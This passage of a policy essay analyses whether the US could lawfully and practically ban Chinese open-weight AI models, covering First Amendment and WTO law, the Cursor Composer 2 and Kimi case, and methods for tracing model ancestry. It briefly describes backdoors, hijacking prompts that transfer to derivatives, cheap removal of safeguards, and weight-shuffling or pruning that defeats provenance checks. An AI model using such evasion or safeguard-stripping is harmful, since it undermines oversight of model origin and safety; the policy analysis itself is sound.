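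The better argument for protection concerns the text that a model helps people write and read. Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on weights might violate users' rights, just as the government could not ban a video game merely because its object code isn't speech. He adds that most users don't need the weights, because they use closed models or access a model through the cloud. That point would not justify a ban on American hosting, which would also cut off cloud access.

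Scholars disagree about how much First Amendment protection a model's answers deserve. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) argues for the most demanding test, under which the government must show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) argues that a model has no intentions, so its outputs are not speech and users have no speech right to receive them. That reasoning would let the government forbid models to criticise the President, which few courts are likely to accept. Mark and Scher take the more defensible position that people keep their speech rights when they use a model to speak, even though the model has none.

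Weights are therefore probably best understood as a tool that people often use for speech. Courts would then have to examine why the government wants the ban and whose activity it restricts.

### What the TikTok ruling would support

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the TikTok law on January 17, 2025. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and used intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not restrict much more speech than necessary. It found that Congress had good reason to stop China from collecting data on TikTok's 170 million American users.

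The government also argued that China could secretly manipulate what Americans saw on TikTok. The D.C. Circuit (2024), the appeals court that heard the case first, accepted both this argument and the data argument, and upheld the law even under the strictest test. The Supreme Court relied only on the data argument and stressed that its ruling was narrow.

The ruling is a strong precedent for banning a Chinese developer's app or API, but a weak one for banning the shop's own copy of Qwen, which sends no data to Alibaba. To ban that copy, the government would need to rely on other risks, such as backdoors or agent hijacking. These risks concern what the software does, so they could justify a restriction that doesn't target anyone's opinions, but the government would need evidence about the particular models.

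Propaganda is a much riskier justification. If Congress banned Qwen for repeating the Communist Party's account of Tiananmen, it would be targeting a viewpoint, and courts nearly always reject such laws. Supporters of a ban who emphasise Chinese censorship may weaken their legal case.

### Publishing, downloading and commercial use

Suppose a researcher in Ohio retrains Qwen and wants to publish the new weights with a paper about them. A rule requiring her to get a licence first would be a prior restraint, meaning government control of expression before it is published. Courts are usually hostile to prior restraints. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for model releases could survive in court if it gave applicants enough procedural protection, but the government would find a ban on her paper much harder to justify.

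A person who downloads Qwen to see how it answers questions about Chinese politics could rely on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* to challenge a ban. The law in that 1965 case required the Post Office to hold foreign "communist political propaganda," including Corliss Lamont's copy of the Chinese magazine *Peking Review*, until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck down the law because having to return the card burdened Lamont's right to receive the material. A complete ban on downloading would burden that right far more, if a court treats the model as a source of information.

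The shop has the weakest claim, because governments routinely regulate the equipment and software that businesses use. A news site that writes with Kimi would have a stronger claim, because the Court has protected the means of producing speech as well as the speech itself. In 1983, it struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink.

A ban limited to hosting and ordinary business use, with exemptions for research, publishing and private study, would therefore probably survive a First Amendment challenge, but a ban as broad as the one in Hawley's bill probably would not.

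### World Trade Organization rules

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules would probably not stop a ban. They limit discrimination against other members' goods and, where a country has made commitments, their services. It is not settled which rules apply to a downloaded model. The United States would in any case invoke the security exception, which lets a member do what it considers necessary to protect its essential security during a war or another "emergency in international relations".

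The United States says each country may judge for itself whether a trade restriction is justified on security grounds. WTO panels have disagreed, and in 2022 one rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium. But the United States could appeal a defeat to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. The ruling would then have no binding effect. China could still bring a complaint for political reasons, although it would have to explain why it keeps American models out of its own market.

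## Could a ban be enforced, and what could be done instead?

The government could enforce a ban fairly well against companies that openly host or sell Chinese models. It would have much more trouble with private copies and with models sold under new names. Several narrower measures would reduce particular risks at less cost to small firms, though none covers every risk.

### From Kimi to Composer 2 to the shop

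Suppose the online shop's engineers buy Cursor to help maintain the website. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.5, and Anysphere trained them further to make Composer 2. The shop pays Anysphere for code that Composer 2 writes. Who would break the law depends on what the ban forbids.

If a ban forbids importing, as Senator Hawley's bill does, the offender is whoever first copied the weights from abroad, perhaps Anysphere or a host it hired. If it forbids building the model into a product and selling it, as the Kaspersky order did, the offender is Anysphere. If it forbids use, the shop also breaks the law, even if nobody there has heard of Kimi. Moonshot would be the hardest to punish because it only published the weights, and did so from Beijing.

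The shop could not have learned about Kimi from Anysphere's launch announcement, which did not mention it, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. A developer known as Fynn found the connection within hours by running a debug proxy, a program that sits between an application and the internet and displays the requests that pass through. Cursor's requests included an internal model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl", evidently short for Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning. Fynn's post about the discovery drew 2.6 million views.

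A regulator can't rely on that kind of carelessness. If Anysphere had renamed the model, the proxy would have shown nothing useful, and a company that knew it was breaking a ban would rename it.

Anysphere then confirmed the connection. Lee Robinson, one of its vice presidents, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the Kimi base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Composer 2 would therefore count as mostly American under a law based on computing, but as Chinese under one based on the origin of the base model. Exempting models with mostly American training would let any well-funded company escape the ban by training a Chinese model further. With no such threshold, the ban would cover every descendant of Kimi indefinitely. Neither rule measures the security risk very well, because a backdoor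 can survive a lot of further training, and so can many harmless behaviors.

The question may soon become harder to answer. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor is training new models from scratch. If those models are trained on Composer 2's answers, they may behave somewhat like Kimi even though they contain none of its weights.

### Can anyone test a model's ancestry?

The most direct test compares weights. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a child model still closely resembles its parent. A tester can write the weights of two models of the same shape as long lists, a and b, and calculate their cosine similarity:

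(a·b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a·b is a sum of products, as in the formula for a linear probe, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists when treated as arrows. The result is close to 1 for near-identical models and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) got 0.998 when they compared a compressed copy of the French model Mistral-7B with the original, and 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

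Their tool combines this comparison with three others and reads only a small sample of each model, so a scan takes about two minutes on a laptop. In its main test, it picked the right parent for all 13 derivative models and made no false matches in 107 comparisons with the wrong parent. This is a good result, but the test was small enough that the true rate of false matches could still be nearly 3%. Hugging Face holds 2.9 million repositories, so automatic removal could delete tens of thousands of models by mistake. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false match the worst mistake such a tool can make, and they designed it to give no answer when the evidence is weak.

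Merged models are harder to trace because their makers blend the weights of several parents. But most blends are close to a weighted average, so a tester who has a list of likely parents can often work out the proportions. For one merged model, the tool estimated shares of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, close to the 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 its maker had published. The tool found no match for a model that its maker had expanded from 32 layers to 48.

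Someone trying to hide a model's origin can shuffle the internal units of one layer and adjust the next layer to compensate. The model still gives the same answers, but its weights no longer line up with those of the model it came from. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, developed a score that such tricks did not change, though they tested it mainly on small models. Pruning, which deletes parts of a model, also defeats simple comparisons. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), the similarity scores from an older weight comparison fell almost to zero for pruned versions of Llama 2, while two newer methods still recognised them. No published method reliably catches someone who can afford to retrain a model on a large scale.

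All of these tests need the weights, and Anysphere keeps Composer 2's weights private. A regulator could demand them, but the shop could not. An outsider can still compare tokenizers, the programs that split text into fragments before a model reads it. Replacing a tokenizer usually means retraining, so derivative models tend to keep their parent's. If two services charge for the same number of fragments on a long list of odd words, they may well share a tokenizer. A shared tokenizer is only a clue to a model's origin, because a developer can also use a published tokenizer for a model trained from scratch.

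Outsiders can also compare how models behave. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test that reduces a model's answers to a fixed set of choices and checks whether a suspected child model makes the same choices as its parent. Comparing behaviour is the only way to look for distillation, because the student model copies the teacher's answers but not its weights.

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to identify which model another model was distilled from. The method replaces each word in a model's answers with its part of speech, counts the patterns that recur, and finds the candidate teacher with the most similar patterns. It was tested on twelve public models descended from small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and it identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve, even though other developers had trained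 them further. It also correctly found that two base models from before the distillation had not learned from R1.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, which compares the suspect model with an older version of itself and measures which teacher's answers have become more likely. The method was almost perfect in the paper's own tests with a single teacher. When Jang and colleagues tried it on their twelve models, it identified all twelve from maths questions, but none from one set of everyday questions and four from another.

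The models in that comparison were derived from student models with at most 7 billion parameters and one documented teacher. Moonshot allegedly used Claude's answers, along with other data, to train a much larger model, and Rawat and colleagues leave cases with several teachers to future work. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) offers a statistical test for ancestry in general that can identify several ancestors, but its experiments only cover models with up to 3 billion parameters. These methods are good enough to guide an investigation, but a court would probably also want payment records, internal emails or the training files.

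### Whom could a regulator reach?

The government could easily enforce a ban through app stores and payment companies, which would stop most ordinary customers from using a Chinese developer's own service. An individual or small company could get around a blocked website with a VPN, which makes a connection seem to come from another country. But Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* says limits on apps and payments would still be effective.

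Officials could also easily police cloud companies' public catalogues, but the same companies rent out bare machines on which customers can install anything. To find Qwen there, a cloud company would have to search its customers' private files, which many customers would not accept.

Hugging Face could quickly delete the official Qwen and Kimi pages. The derivatives would take longer, because Bin Adil and Aamir cite a finding that over 60% of the models on the site have no documented parent. At two minutes each, scanning every repository would take one computer

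2.9 million × 2 minutes ≈ 11 years,

or a hundred computers about 40 days. That is feasible, although people would keep sharing copies through foreign sites and file-sharing networks.

Large customers could enforce a ban more widely than officials could. A bank or a defence contractor can demand a written statement of origin from every software supplier, including small vendors no regulator has heard of, and drop any that refuses.

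The government would have great difficulty detecting a firm that already runs Qwen on its own machines, though it might find out from a former employee, a lawsuit or the investigation of a break-in. It could identify a foreign host that accepts American customers, but would mostly be unable to enforce the ban against it.

MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that a ban could be enforced despite all this. He compares it to gun control, which governments enforce even though some criminals keep their guns. He says a ban would push forbidden models underground and make them unattractive to ordinary companies. He is right about ordinary companies. The shop's owner is unlikely to risk a federal penalty to save a few hundred dollars a month. But MacCarthy wants to ban only models that fail a safety test, and the people who would use those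 models dangerously are the least likely to obey.

### Which alternative deals with which risk?

The table compares a ban on all business use with six alternatives. "Misuse" means criminals using a capable model, and "copying" means distillation from American models without permission.

| Option | Data leakage | Backdoors | Misuse | Copying | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all business use | Stops most of it | Removes Chinese models, good and bad | Little effect | Cuts some developers' income | Ends it, by removing the models at once |
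| Public disclosure | Helps if the notice says who runs the model | Little effect | None | Little effect | Shows how widespread it is |
| AI bill of materials | Helps buyers avoid foreign APIs | Helps buyers find affected products | None | None | Helps firms plan a replacement |
| Ban for government and critical infrastructure | Strong, within those uses | Strong, within those uses | None | Little effect | Strong, within those uses |
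| Secure-hosting duties | Strong at American hosts | Some, through testing | Some, through account checks | None | None |
| Safety tests for all models | Little effect | Some | Some, if tests come before release | None | Little effect |
| Funding for American open models | Some, if firms leave foreign APIs | Some, if firms switch | None, and could add to it | None | Strong, if the models are good enough |

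No alternative in the table does much about copying, which calls for action against the developers involved. The Atlantic Council suggests enforcing the rules on credential fraud and prosecuting trade secret theft where it can be proved, neither of which costs the shop anything.

### Telling buyers what is inside

Public disclosure would be the least burdensome option for a firm that knows which models it uses. Airbnb described its use of Chinese models to Reuters in one sentence and could post something similar on its website. The shop would find disclosure harder because it would have to ask Anysphere and every other software supplier which models their products use. Exempting small customers would solve most of this problem.

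Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that a label would be meaningless without public test results. Customers might treat a private copy of Qwen like an app that sends their messages to China. A better label would identify the model and who runs it, and link to any government evaluation. Officials may not want that much detail, though, because part of the purpose, according to AsiaOne, is to "name and shame" companies.

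An AI bill of materials would give similar information to the buyer instead of the public. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) recommends that firms record each model's source, version, licence, file hashes, hosting location and owner. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and matching hashes can prove that two files are identical. Fine-tuning changes the file and therefore the hash, so buyers can't use the hash to identify a fine-tuned model's parent, and the list also has to name it.

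This would improve security even without a ban. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that malicious prompts designed for a base model work better on its descendants than prompts designed for unrelated models. If someone discovers a new way to hijack Kimi K2.5, a company that uses Composer 2 and knows it was built on Kimi can ask Anysphere for a fix. Users of a product built on Llama could do the same with its developer.

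The weakness of a bill of materials is that the vendor writes it. Anysphere knew that Composer 2 came from Kimi and did not say so at launch, and a less careful vendor may not know which model its own was built on. But a disclosure in a contract carries more legal risk than a blog post, where leaving something out is usually legal. A false statement in a contract can lead to a lawsuit, and an auditor could then check the weights. The government would also have to keep the form short, because the Huawei rules showed that declarations can cost contractors billions before anyone replaces a device.

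### Narrower bans and duties for hosts

A ban limited to government and critical infrastructure would cover the places where a backdoor could do the most damage. It would not affect the shop, but a small software company with one federal customer would probably remove Chinese models for all its customers rather than maintain two versions.

Just Security doubts that this boundary would hold, because code written for a startup today may end up with a defence contractor tomorrow. It may, but the contractor has to review such code anyway, since American models and human programmers also write insecure code. Lawmakers would still have to define critical uses narrowly, so that a water utility could keep its billing chatbot.

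Secure-hosting duties would suit small firms better than most of the other options, because the host would do the testing. A reasonable rule would list specific duties, such as testing for known hijacking methods, keeping customers' data away from the developer and closing accounts used for attacks. The host would be liable for neglecting a duty, but not for every failure of the model. The White House's 2025 draft order instead demanded a guarantee of security.

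Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, notes that hosts may already offer contractual protections and established security controls, but using a host gives the customer another vendor to manage. Hosts would pass on the cost of new duties. For the invoice company that spends $390 a month on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a 50% price rise would add $195 a month, compared with about $2,400 for a move to GPT-6.1 Terra.

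Some firms would run the models themselves to avoid the duties. That is realistic for users of small Qwen models, but rarely for users of Kimi K3. Foreign hosts might also offer lower prices, but customers who used them would give up the protection of the American rules.

### Safety tests for every model

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring capable models from any country to pass tests before entering the American market. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, and the government could withdraw a model if later tests revealed a new fault. A capability threshold would exempt the small models that many firms run themselves. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a related system in which developers would release riskier models less openly.

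Testing would cost little compared with most of the other proposals. A Just Security article estimates that $60 million a year could pay for a robust testing programme at CAISI. How fast the programme works may depend more on officials than on money. The article's author, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, saw CAISI test DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months.

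The usual objection to testing is that anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards after it passes. The House Homeland Security Committee says that doing so to Zhipu's newest model takes only a few thousand dollars of computing. MacCarthy replies that people can strip the safeguards from closed models too, but this is a weak answer because the developer of a closed model can shut down an offending account. A stronger answer is to test open-weight models with their safeguards already removed and judge them by the worst they can do.

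That only helps if the tests come before publication, as the British and American tests of K3's hacking ability did. Access to American customers would give Chinese developers a reason to cooperate. But if a developer published a model that failed, the government would have to ban it and face the same enforcement problems.

Derivatives are a problem here too, because a small fine-tuning run can change a model's behaviour considerably. Kimi's result may therefore not hold for Composer 2. But requiring a full test of every derivative would be far too expensive for a small firm that retrains Qwen on its own support conversations. A sensible rule might require testing only from companies that sell a substantially retrained model to many customers, which would include Anysphere but not the small firm.

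### Building the alternative

Better American open-weight models are the only option in the table that would give small firms more choice. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Direct funding is expensive, but the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a trade that would need much less public money. American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. To get it, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations.

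The schedule matters because American developers release open models irregularly, so a firm cannot plan its product around the next one. With regular releases, the invoice company could build on an American model and expect a successor. Competition between hosts would also keep prices close to the cost of computing, as it does now for Chinese models.

A capable American open model would help criminals as well as businesses, and Chinese developers could download it too. The evaluations are meant to address the criminal risk, and the added danger is small if equally capable Chinese models are already public. But a laboratory that releases only clearly safe models may release ones that are too weak to replace Kimi. The proposal would work best for routine jobs such as customer support and document summaries, which a model well behind the frontier can do. It would work less well for coding tools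 like Cursor, whose customers want both an excellent model and a low price.
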